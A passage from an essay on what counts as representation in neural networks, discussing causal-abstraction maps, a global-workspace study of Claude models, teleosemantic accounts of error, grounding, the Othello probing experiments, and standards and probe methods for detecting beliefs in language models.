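The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, in which every substituted value comes from running the network on other inputs, possibly with substitutions in those runs too. Roughly, the second assumption lets the map identify which input produced an activation, and the third guarantees that some activation gives whatever answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that such a map amounts to extreme overfitting. They also argue that practical language models come close to meeting the assumptions, although these are idealisations.

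Their experiments show that researchers can also find such maps in practice. They trained a small network on the matching-pairs task. With linear maps, agreement with the two-variable algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. The earlier finding about where these variables are located in the network therefore depended on the choice of map. When Sutter and colleagues used their most complex map on a network with random weights, accuracy was still over 80 per cent.

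They also tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm had one inner variable, the order of the two names. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect agreement throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps approached perfect agreement only in the fully trained model.

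Random networks don't perform the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. These results suggest that the problem is wider in practice than in theory. Much of the success came from the researcher's tool, as it did with probes on untrained networks. Here it is harder to argue that the network at least contained the relevant information and used it, because an untrained network has no ability to do the task that such use could explain.

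As a remedy, Sutter and colleagues discuss restricting the map. A researcher with good reason to think that a network encodes a property linearly should allow only linear maps. Otherwise the researcher has to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity and has no principled way to do so, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour linear maps because these became more accurate as the model improved during training, but they say that they can't justify this formally. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that it too may have learned part of the task itself.

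### An older argument about computation

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a version of this problem when they argued that computation becomes trivial if it requires only a mapping from physical states to computational ones. A rock warming in the sun, for instance, passes through a series of states that we could label as the steps of a calculation. Facchin's mapping from an adder's states to US presidents depends on the same freedom to choose labels.

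The usual reply is that the labels must also correctly describe what would have happened under other conditions. In 1996, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that a system must have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them. The labels on the rock fail this requirement because they describe only the states the rock actually passed through.

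Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the networks in Sutter and colleagues' theorem do not fail in this way. The theorem shows that every algorithm still fits even when interventions on the network must have the results that the algorithm predicts. This makes it a stronger triviality argument than the original ones, and more worrying for functional accounts of representation, because causal structure was supposed to separate genuine computation from relabelling.

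They respond by accepting a minimal notion of implementation, on which the network does implement all these algorithms. Someone who knew the map could use it to control the network exactly as the algorithm specifies. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. Researchers usually want to predict what a system will do on inputs they haven't tried. If a child solves the matching-pairs task with shapes and faces by using the two-variable algorithm, the child should also solve it with arrows pointing up and down.

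Sutter and colleagues' experiments give this response some support. A map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set, apparently because it had learned something about the particular names. In contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Huang and colleagues (2025) used variables found with linear maps to help predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of its task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

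However, generalisation does not exclude every bad map. The absurd algorithm would match the three-unit network no matter how many new sentences we tested, because the map depends only on each sentence's number and topic. Geiger, Harding and Icard also value simple and compact algorithms, and by that standard the absurd algorithm is worse, because it needs two variables and a contrived map, while "check the number of the subject" needs one variable and no map.

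So the use test needs a limit on the map, just as the information test needs a limit on the probe. With only linear maps allowed, the test classifies all three units correctly. Whether this limit is also right for language models is an empirical question. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found small networks that store sequences non-linearly, using the size of a vector as well as its direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard say there is no known example of a pretrained large language model encoding a variable with a causal role non-linearly. This supports a linear limit for now, although researchers who search mainly with linear tools are unlikely to find exceptions.

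Even a successful match may not settle which algorithm a network uses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, citing a finding by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can fit one network. They instead ask whether two networks work in the same way, without first specifying what that way is. They create many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether linear comparisons of the activations can distinguish one network's variants from the other's.

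Sun and Toneva tested this on a case with a known answer. They built networks that used six methods to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sorted the list and two counted its members. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting methods but 0.01 between those and the counting methods. The test can therefore detect differences between networks that give the same answers. It also relies on linear comparison, so the question of which maps to allow remains.

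### States available to many processes

A vast number of states in a large model contribute to its output. One way to narrow them down is to require that a state be available to many processes, including those that produce verbal reports. This idea comes from *global workspace theory* in neuroscience, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes that work largely in isolation, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read from.

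Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states with this role in the company's Claude models, without taking a position on whether the models have experiences. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction in each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. It calculates how a small change to the activations would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand varied prompts, so the direction reflects a general tendency to produce the token.

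The researchers call an activation part of the *J-space* if it combines a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. They can split any activation into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, so most of what the model computes is outside the J-space.

They then ran interchange-style experiments on each part. In one, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when the researchers swapped that direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". This result is not very surprising, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. To make the test fairer, they found directions for concepts without using the lens and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space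 part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder, even though the J-space part carried only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

The better evidence comes from reasoning that the model does not put into words. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They compared the two parts again on 90 such prompts. Swapping the J-space part produced the predicted answer in 61 per cent of trials, against 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from altering the J-space in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent.

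A shared workspace should also supply the same information to different processes. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China. Across 16 types of question about countries, animals, months and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may fail to find the directions the model uses for them.

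Other experiments identified information that the model uses without the J-space. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages.

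In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking each line's length. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping number directions did not affect where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same kind of swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

These results suggest that availability to report and reasoning picks out a smaller class of states than use alone. The evidence is limited, because some experiments used only a handful of passages, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and most of the work was on Anthropic's own models. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the version of workspace theory that inspired the study. They say in *Does Claude possess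 a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers and that the report changed partly in response. Their commentary was therefore part of the study's development, not an independent replication.

Reserving the word "representation" for this smaller class would be a mistake. The model's state for line length lies outside the J-space, but it carries information that the model uses to decide where to break the line, so it probably meets Harding's first two conditions. Anyone explaining how the model lays out text would need to mention it. Conversely, "Spanish" appeared in the J-space while the model was continuing the Spanish passage, but swapping it had no effect on that task, so the direction mattered as little to the output there as *h*₂ does in the three-unit network.

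## The error test: what a state represents and when it is wrong

The information and use tests identify states that a network relies on, but neither explains what it means for such a state to be wrong. Harding's third condition addresses this by requiring that misrepresentation be possible.

### Why correlation cannot account for error

If a state represents whatever causes it, it can never be wrong. Suppose that a state of someone's brain represents dogs because dogs cause it, and one dark evening a horse causes the same state. We would naturally say that the person mistook a horse for a dog. But by this criterion the state represents dogs *or* horses in poor light, so it was right about the horse. Any other apparent mistake can be added to the list in the same way. Landau and Keren trace this difficulty, called the *disjunction problem*, to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. They add that a dog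 is only one link in the chain of causes, which also includes the light it reflects and the image on the retina. Causation alone doesn't determine which link the state represents.

Measuring the correlation more exactly does not tell us when a state is wrong. If a unit is active for every dog and for one horse in ten, it carries less information about which animal is present than a perfect dog detector would. But in terms of mutual information, its responses to horses are noise, not errors. The unit is also a perfect detector of the class "dogs and those particular horses". To call its response to a horse a mistake, we need a reason to think that it *should* be active only for dogs.

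In *teleosemantic* theories, what a state represents and when it is wrong depend on its function, which comes from a history of selection or learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of neurons in the visual cortex that detect edges. Evolution selected these neurons because their activity correlated with real edges, so detecting edges is their function. A neuron that fires when there is no edge therefore misrepresents the scene, even though something caused it to fire.

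This solution makes error depend on the past, so under Shea's theory a network whose weights arose at random has no representations. Landau and Keren discuss the same issue using Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a human being that lightning creates by accident. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they would acquire it as Swampman learned from feedback.

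### Correcting a state

Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. A layer whose activations carry no information about parts of speech does not misrepresent them. When a layer does misrepresent a part of speech, its activations generally carry this information, but the downstream system treats the activations on one input as indicating the wrong label.

To test for this, researchers change the state so that it indicates the right label and see whether the output improves. Let *q* be a distribution over the labels, such as a probability of 1 for "noun" and 0 for everything else. An intervention *a* meets the *modify condition* for *q* if, for every successful stand-in *g* for the downstream system,

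*D*(*q* ‖ *g(a(h(s)))*) < *D*(*q* ‖ *g(h(s))*)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and is larger the more they differ. The intervention must therefore bring every stand-in's prediction closer to *q*. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.1 for the word "waltzes", and the intervention raises this to 0.8, the divergence from the true label falls from 3.3 bits to 0.3.

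A full *modify intervention* must also meet the control condition, which requires it to leave predictions about other properties nearly unchanged. Harding calls a modify intervention a *correct intervention* when *q* is the true label distribution. A state misrepresents a property if and only if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way. In Harding's invented example, BERT rejected a sentence about waltzes because it misrepresented a noun as a verb. That explanation holds for a given layer only if moving the layer's state towards "noun" makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

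Researchers can approximate such an intervention by adjusting the activations in small steps that each reduce a probe's error. Harding suggests penalizing steps that change other probes' predictions. The error test requires inputs on which the model fails, whereas the use test mainly involves inputs on which it succeeds.

### Breaking and repairing the three units

The three-unit network never makes an error on its own, so we have to cause one. For "The key is lost", *h*₁ is 0, the score is −1 and the network outputs "singular". If we force *h*₁ to 1, the score becomes 2 − 1 = 1 and the network wrongly outputs "plural". Setting *h*₁ back to 0 makes the output correct again.

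| Change on "The key is lost" | Score | Answer | Answer after restoring the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ from 0 to 1 | 1 | plural (wrong) | singular |
| *h*₂ from 0 to 1 | −1 | singular | singular |
| *h*₃ from 1 to 0 | 0 | plural (wrong) | singular |

Breaking the constant unit *h*₃ and then repairing it spoils and restores the output, as it does for *h*₁, but the same is true of almost any working part. *h*₃ does not qualify as a representation of number because it carries no information about number, so none of its values stands for "singular" or "plural". As with the use test, we have to apply the information test first.

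Once we have specified the task and the labels, the error test excludes no further states in this network. If a unit has different values for singular and plural subjects, and the answer depends on that difference, then the wrong value will produce a wrong answer. The possibility of error therefore follows almost automatically from information and use. The error test matters more for deciding what a state represents, because we can't call a value wrong without choosing a property for it to be wrong about.

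### The choice of task and label

In the four example sentences, the subject is the only noun before the verb. So *h*₁ matches two properties equally well: whether the subject is plural, and whether the noun nearest to the verb is plural. These properties differ in "The key to the cabinets is lost", where the subject is singular but the noun nearest to the verb is plural.

Nothing so far determines what *h*₁ will be for this sentence, since that depends on how the upstream system handles phrases it has not met before. There are two possibilities:

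| Value of *h*₁ | If it represents the subject's number | If it represents the nearest noun's number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accurate | mistaken | singular |
| 1 | mistaken | accurate | plural |

Suppose *h*₁ is 1. If the task is to give the subject's number, "plural" is wrong, and changing *h*₁ to 0 improves the answer. By Harding's test, *h*₁ then misrepresents the subject. But if the task is to give the number of the nearest noun, "plural" is right, and changing *h*₁ would make the answer worse. The activations and weights are the same in both cases. Only the standard for a good answer differs, and in Harding's framework the experimenter stipulates that standard.

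More data would help with part of this problem. If the two nouns varied independently across a larger set of sentences, a unit that always followed the nearest noun would carry 1 bit about that noun and 0 bits about the subject. It would then be better to say that *h*₁ correctly represents the nearest noun and that the network relies on the wrong property. Saying that *h*₁ keeps misrepresenting the subject would be misleading. An engineer would fix an occasional false value with a repair upstream, but would need to train the network differently if it relied on the wrong property.

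Still, we can find out which property a unit follows without learning which one it should follow. The training history does not settle this either if the two properties occurred together in every training sentence, because following either one would have been rewarded equally. The same difficulty arises with Egan's frog, over whether its state represents flies or small dark moving things.

Language models have a further complication, because engineers usually train them in stages, and the standard for error can change between stages. During pre-training, the correct next word is whichever word the writer used. Some people write "The key to the cabinets are lost", so a model that gives "are" a substantial probability may be predicting its training text well. If engineers then tune the model to judge grammar, "are" is a mistake. A state that raised the probability of "are" may have succeeded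 by the first standard and failed by the second.

Harding leaves open which stage sets the standard. It is also unclear whether a model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt has learned it in the relevant sense, since its weights do not change. Harding adds that selection also occurs among models, because people stop using the less successful ones.

It seems better to take the standard for a state's errors from whichever stage of training explains why the network still uses that state as it does. The latest stage may not explain this, since tuning may leave many states unchanged. This approach fits Shea's emphasis on what training has stabilised, and it implies that two states in one model could have different standards. To find the right standard, we would have to compare the model before and after tuning. Harding avoids this comparison by stipulating the task.

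### Whether text can connect a state to the world

Grammatical number is a property of the sentences a language model receives. It is harder to see how the model could be right or wrong about coconuts. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this difficulty in 2020 with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It can reply suitably to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signal to the fruit.

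Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding question about neural networks the "vector grounding problem": how can vectors be about things in the world, independently of anyone's interpretation? They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding". Researchers may mean that a representation connects to:

- things in the world
- sensory and motor representations
- other words
- an understanding shared between speakers
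- a store of knowledge

They argue that only *referential grounding*, a connection to things in the world, solves the problem. Linking a word to an image, for instance, leaves open what makes the image about anything.

This is why they deny that adding cameras and robot bodies would solve the problem. They imagine a model that learns to predict recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. The model would have rich links between words, sights and movements, but like a language model, it would learn only from records that other beings produced. If training on records rules out reference, it does so for this model too.

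Their positive proposal has two parts. The first is that text carries information about the world because the people who wrote it were in contact with the world. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) sees a significant obstacle in the fact that people constantly write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is a good objection to treating a model's "coconut" state as a coconut detector, but it is weaker against states that carry lasting facts, such as where Paris is, because texts from many places and times agree on those.

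The second part concerns function. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet the historical requirement, especially those tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In Harding's summary, tuning encourages models to perform tasks that involve the world. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting that a flat-earther's essay will call the earth flat. But if raters reward true answers during tuning, a state that carries information about the earth's actual shape becomes useful because it is accurate, and it can then be wrong about the earth rather than about a text.

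However, raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so training will reinforce any misconception they share. The model's states may therefore have acquired the function of tracking either the facts or what raters will approve. These coincide in most of the training data, as the two properties of nouns did. Feedback that doesn't depend on opinion, such as whether a program written by the model runs or fails, would help to separate them.

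Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the right notion but still considers the problem unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that models now often handle more than text and work inside systems that use tools. The octopus is a less accurate picture of such systems, but by Coelho Mollo and Millière's own argument, extra kinds of input are not enough for reference.

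### Matching the structure of the world

Another approach starts from *structural correspondence*, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. Ramsey required this of structural representations, and researchers have found many examples of it in language models.

Williams describes a study in which Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave colour words to BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text. They compared distances between the resulting activations with distances between the colours in CIELAB, a coordinate system based on how people perceive colour. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, with a modest but statistically significant correspondence. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia models. Events fell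 in chronological order along some directions in activation space.

Such findings alone do not establish representation, because structural correspondences are very easy to find. Williams makes this point, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière, who allow a possible exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions.

According to Williams, a correspondence can help ground content if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at a task. The standard example is the rat's map of place cells. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and in several models of navigation, the rat uses these links to find a short route before setting off. If the links matched the terrain less well, the rat would choose worse routes. To test a language model in a comparable way, researchers could gradually distort its arrangement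 of colours and check whether its answers about colour became correspondingly worse.

Even a positive result might not show that the states are about colours. Williams points out that a set of states may correspond to one structure only because it corresponds to another that explains the system's success more directly. Here, the other structure would be a pattern in language. People may use "red" and "orange" in similar contexts because the colours are similar, and a model that captured only the contexts would match the colours as a side effect. Williams thinks it is a live empirical possibility that text-based models represent the world, but finds it hard to see how models confined to text could be engaged in the right kind of task.

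The choice of task therefore matters as much here as it did for *h*₁. If the model's task is to continue texts, the pattern of word use explains its success, and the colours explain only why that pattern exists. If its task is to give true answers about colours, its success depends on the colours themselves.

### The board inside an Othello model

The most famous evidence that a model can learn structure it was never told about comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves, yet it almost always made legal ones. The legal moves depend on which squares hold black and white discs, and this changes constantly because a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own color. Li and colleagues therefore looked for the state of the board in the model's activations.

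A probe for each of the 64 squares classified it as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent for the trained model, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained copy. This difference makes it unlikely that the low error rate came from the probes alone.

The researchers then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probes indicated that a chosen square had changed, which is the method Harding describes for approximating a modify intervention. They tested whether the model's moves would then fit the real board or the altered one. Its predictions contained an average of about 2.7 errors relative to the altered board before the change and about 0.1 afterwards. The result held even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce.

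This is the same experiment as forcing *h*₁ to 1, but on a network that nobody designed by hand. The altered state leads the model to moves that would be legal if the state were accurate, but some of them are illegal on the real board. The result is good evidence that the model uses information about the board, and it gives a clear sense in which the state can be wrong.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) redescribed what the state represents, replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. Linear probes then classified about 99 per cent of squares correctly in the later layers, and adding a vector to the activations was enough to change the model's moves. The earlier linear probes had failed because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. The same kind of dependence prevents a linear probe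 from detecting whether a sentence in the three-unit network is *mixed*. Li and colleagues had used labels that suit people watching the game but don't match how the model encodes the board.

Others have questioned whether the model has anything as unified as a board. An analysis by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others (2024) suggested that it works out the squares with many local rules instead of one general procedure. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tuned Othello models to output the whole board and found that the incorrect boards often still allowed the same legal next moves as the real ones. This suggests that a model may recover only as much of the board as it needs to choose a move. If so, "the board" overstates the content, and some apparent errors about individual squares may not be errors.

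These experiments also do less to settle the debate about grounding than their fame suggests. The sequence of moves determines the board, so the state of the board is a property of the input, even though the input never mentions it. A program also generated the games that Li and colleagues used for these results by picking legal moves at random, so there were no physical discs for the model's states to be about. The experiments refute the claim that a network trained on sequences can capture only surface patterns, but they do not show how a state could be about Paris, whose location no prompt determines.

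### Whether the theories presuppose what they explain

All these accounts explain error by how a system uses its states. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that such explanations leave out how a physical system first comes to have representations. Wu claims that five major approaches, including teleosemantics, can't explain this without assuming that the system already has some.

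Wu examines "content-manipulable representation". Such a state is about something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and it can be wrong by a standard within the system's own organisation. Wu contrasts this with a mere statistical encoding of patterns in data.

Wu accepts that natural selection does not presuppose representation, but claims that the use it favours does. On Wu's reading of teleosemantics, a selected state has a function because later processes already use it as a guiding representation. Explaining that use requires an earlier representation, whose use must be explained in turn. Every explanation has to stop somewhere, but Wu thinks this one stops in the wrong place, like an account of the first replicator that appeals to genetic replication.

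We can test this claim on the three-unit network. Suppose the weight on *h*₁ starts at 0 and a training rule adds ½ to it whenever the network answers "singular" for a plural subject. For simplicity, the other weights stay fixed. At first, the score is always −1 and the network always answers "singular". *h*₁ carries information about the subject, but the network does not use it or *h*₂. After two mistakes the weight is 1, the score for a plural subject is 1 − 1 = 0, and the network answers "plural". The network now depends on *h*₁ because the unit matches the subject's number.

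This explanation involves only a correlation, a weight and a rule for changing the weight. It doesn't rely on anything having used *h*₁ as a representation before training, so there is no earlier representation to explain. Wu would answer that it describes only a physical arrangement and doesn't explain why that arrangement counts as representing. But a functional theory is a claim about which arrangements count as representing. Someone may think that claim is false or too undemanding, but neither objection shows that it is circular.

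Wu's argument works better against Egan's account, which Wu says faces the same difficulty. Egan can specify without circularity which states are eligible for a gloss, because a state's causal role does not depend on its content. But a theorist has to supply the gloss, and that theorist presumably already has thoughts about the world, so the account could not explain how there came to be any thinkers. Egan does not offer it for that purpose, and Wu says that the diagnosis does not refute theories within their proper domains.

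The paper uses language models as an illustration and doesn't claim to prove that they lack content. It cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models reasoned worse when a problem's content departed from familiar associations, even though its logic stayed the same. Those studies tested particular models, which newer ones have since overtaken. Some states inside the tested models may still have represented something, since a system can have representations and reason badly with them.

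Wu's requirement of an internal standard is harder to dismiss, because it would exclude states that Harding's test accepts. When we force *h*₁ to the wrong value, nothing in the trained network detects the mistake. The answer is wrong only by our labels, and during training the corrections also came from outside the network. Researchers could look for an internal standard in a larger model by giving a state a false value and checking whether later layers detect the conflict with the rest of the input and correct it. They would still have to distinguish this from a back-up mechanism that overwrites the state whether or not it is false.

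## Inner states that might count as beliefs

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, note that capable language models that read "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" answer "blue" when asked about Anna and "red" when asked about the world. Some state in such a model must therefore concern the cup's being blue, and it may well meet all of Harding's conditions. It carries information about the story, the model uses it to answer questions about Anna, and it could misrepresent what she thinks. Yet the model does not take the cup to be blue. Believing something means taking it to be true and acting on it, and a system can represent a blue cup without doing either.

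The three-unit network has the same gap. If *h*₁ tracks the subject's grammatical number, it is 1 for both "The keys are lost" and "The keys are not lost". The unit represents something about the sentence, but it doesn't indicate whether the keys are lost.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), proposes that a model needs an internal tag to have beliefs. The model would mark a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and use that mark along with other information to work out what to output.

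### Why look inside the network

Economists and decision theorists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices. Suppose that someone reports a probability *x* for a claim, and we pay them 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. This payment rule uses the *Brier score*, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. If the probability they really assign is *p*, their expected payment is

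*p*(1 − (1 − *x*)²) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²) = 1 − *p* + *p*² − (*x* − *p*)²

The expected payment is highest when *x* = *p*, that is, when people report how sure they actually are. Someone who is 70 per cent sure can expect 79 cents for reporting 0.7 but only 70 cents for reporting 1.

A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. But researchers can read and alter the model's activations, and they can start every test with its memory blank. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the network, though they grant that many theories, including those that judge belief by behaviour, do not require an internal tag.

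Some critics, including Shanahan in 2022, argue that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favoured people for reproducing rather than for believing truths, yet people track the truth in some areas as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, which is all Herrmann and Levinstein claim. They accept that research may find no suitable state.

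### Four conditions for a belief-like state

A candidate belief is an internal state together with a way of decoding it, usually a probe that classifies each sentence as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for counting the candidate as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

*Accuracy* requires the verdicts to be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. If the state yields degrees of confidence, researchers can score them with a rule such as the Brier score. The condition is included because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. It also resembles a principle of interpretation in the work of Donald Davidson and David Lewis. To make sense of a stranger's language, we have to assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, though not necessarily about monetary policy.

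Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's beliefs to be accurate, not just reasonable given its training data. A model could have terrible beliefs because it was trained on terrible data, but they consider the weaker requirement impractical because it is hard to know which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after being trained on most of the high-quality internet. However, testing for accuracy requires sentences that researchers can label with confidence, and many other properties coincide with truth on such sentences, so an accurate probe may have detected one of those properties instead of truth.

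*Coherence* requires a model's true and false tags to be consistent with one another. A model that tags "Paris is in France" as true should tag "Paris is not in France" as false. Rephrasing a claim shouldn't change its tag, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same tag as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The tags should also extend to combinations of sentences, such as two claims joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not assign high confidence to both "even" and "odd". Coherence is too weak on its own, because tags that matched the facts of an imaginary world would also be consistent.

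*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If truth lay along one direction for sentences about cities and along the opposite direction for sentences about numbers, the condition would fail, even though each direction worked in its own domain. The condition matters because researchers want to decode a model's beliefs about questions they can't answer themselves, and they have to calibrate the decoder on questions they can. However, a state that tracks whether a sentence contains the word "not" would also meet this condition.

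Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements could differ between statements about cities and their negations. A model might track truth separately for different kinds of statements, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth. With better tools, researchers might learn where to look for the model's verdict on each kind of statement, and such a model could then satisfy the condition.

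*Use* requires the model to rely on the state in a role appropriate to belief. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, then altered the activations that seemed to encode the answer. If such changes systematically worsen performance, the model was probably using the state. The right role is harder to specify. Honest and deceptive models would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would say different things. Use is clearly not enough, since the three-unit network uses *h*₁.

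Accuracy replaces Harding's condition that a state carry information. Use is much the same in both accounts, although the proper use of a belief is harder to specify than the proper use of grammatical number. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant here, because any state that tags claims as true can tag the wrong ones. Coherence and uniformity are additional requirements for belief, with no counterpart in Harding's account.

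### Two attempts to build a lie detector

The case for requiring several conditions rests partly on experiments that relied on one. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods for reading a model's beliefs from its activations. They used LLaMA 30b, a Meta model long since surpassed by newer ones, so their results are now useful mainly for evaluating the methods.

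Azaria and Mitchell developed the accuracy-based method. They wrote 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. One false statement is "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." They trained multilayer probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, to check that the probes had found something more general than facts about one subject. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with added statements about capital cities, the probes scored between 69 and 97 per cent, depending on the topic and layer.

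Those statements included few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of them, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They tested the original probes on these sentences. They then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the un-negated versions of the test sentences, and on negated statements about another topic.

| Layer | Facts | Facts, negated | Same, after extra training | Companies | Companies, negated | Same, after extra training |
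|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent on the negated facts, and most of the original probes scored lower. A probe that detected truth would score about 82 per cent, while one unaffected by "not" would score about 18 per cent, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right on the positive version. The actual scores lie between these two, so the probes had apparently detected something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences and only partly changes when those sentences are negated.

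The other method, contrast-consistent search, relies on coherence and uses no labels. Burns and colleagues trained a probe *p* on pairs consisting of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻. For each pair, training reduces the sum of two penalties:

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first penalty pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from giving every sentence a probability of ½. Nothing in the formula mentions whether *x*⁺ is true. A made-up example shows the difficulty:

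| Sentence | Probe that detects truth | Probe that detects the absence of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| The earth is round | 1 | 1 |
| The earth is not round | 0 | 0 |
| Penguins can fly | 0 | 1 |
| Penguins can not fly | 1 | 0 |

Both probes assign 1 to one sentence in each pair and 0 to the other, so both have a total penalty of zero. But the probe that detects the absence of "not" labels only half of the sentences correctly.

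Burns and colleagues foresaw this problem and tried to prevent it by rescaling the activations of positive and negated sentences separately, so that both groups had the same average. They reported accuracies often above 80 per cent. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the rescaling did not work. The probes achieved low penalties but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, and the method's lowest possible score is 50 per cent. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for positive sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each group were true, so that probe had evidently learned to detect negation. In the eighth layer from the end, the probe achieved a low penalty in some other way and was still no better than chance.

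### What fits the labels as well as truth

Better training data would fix the trouble with "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection would remain. A probe learns to predict the *labels*, and researchers can label only claims that are clear and settled. They can't include "We are morally responsible for our choices" or a disputed claim about the minimum wage. On the claims that are left, a probe could do very well by detecting any of these properties:

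- The sentence is true and easy to verify online.
- The sentence is true and most people believe it.
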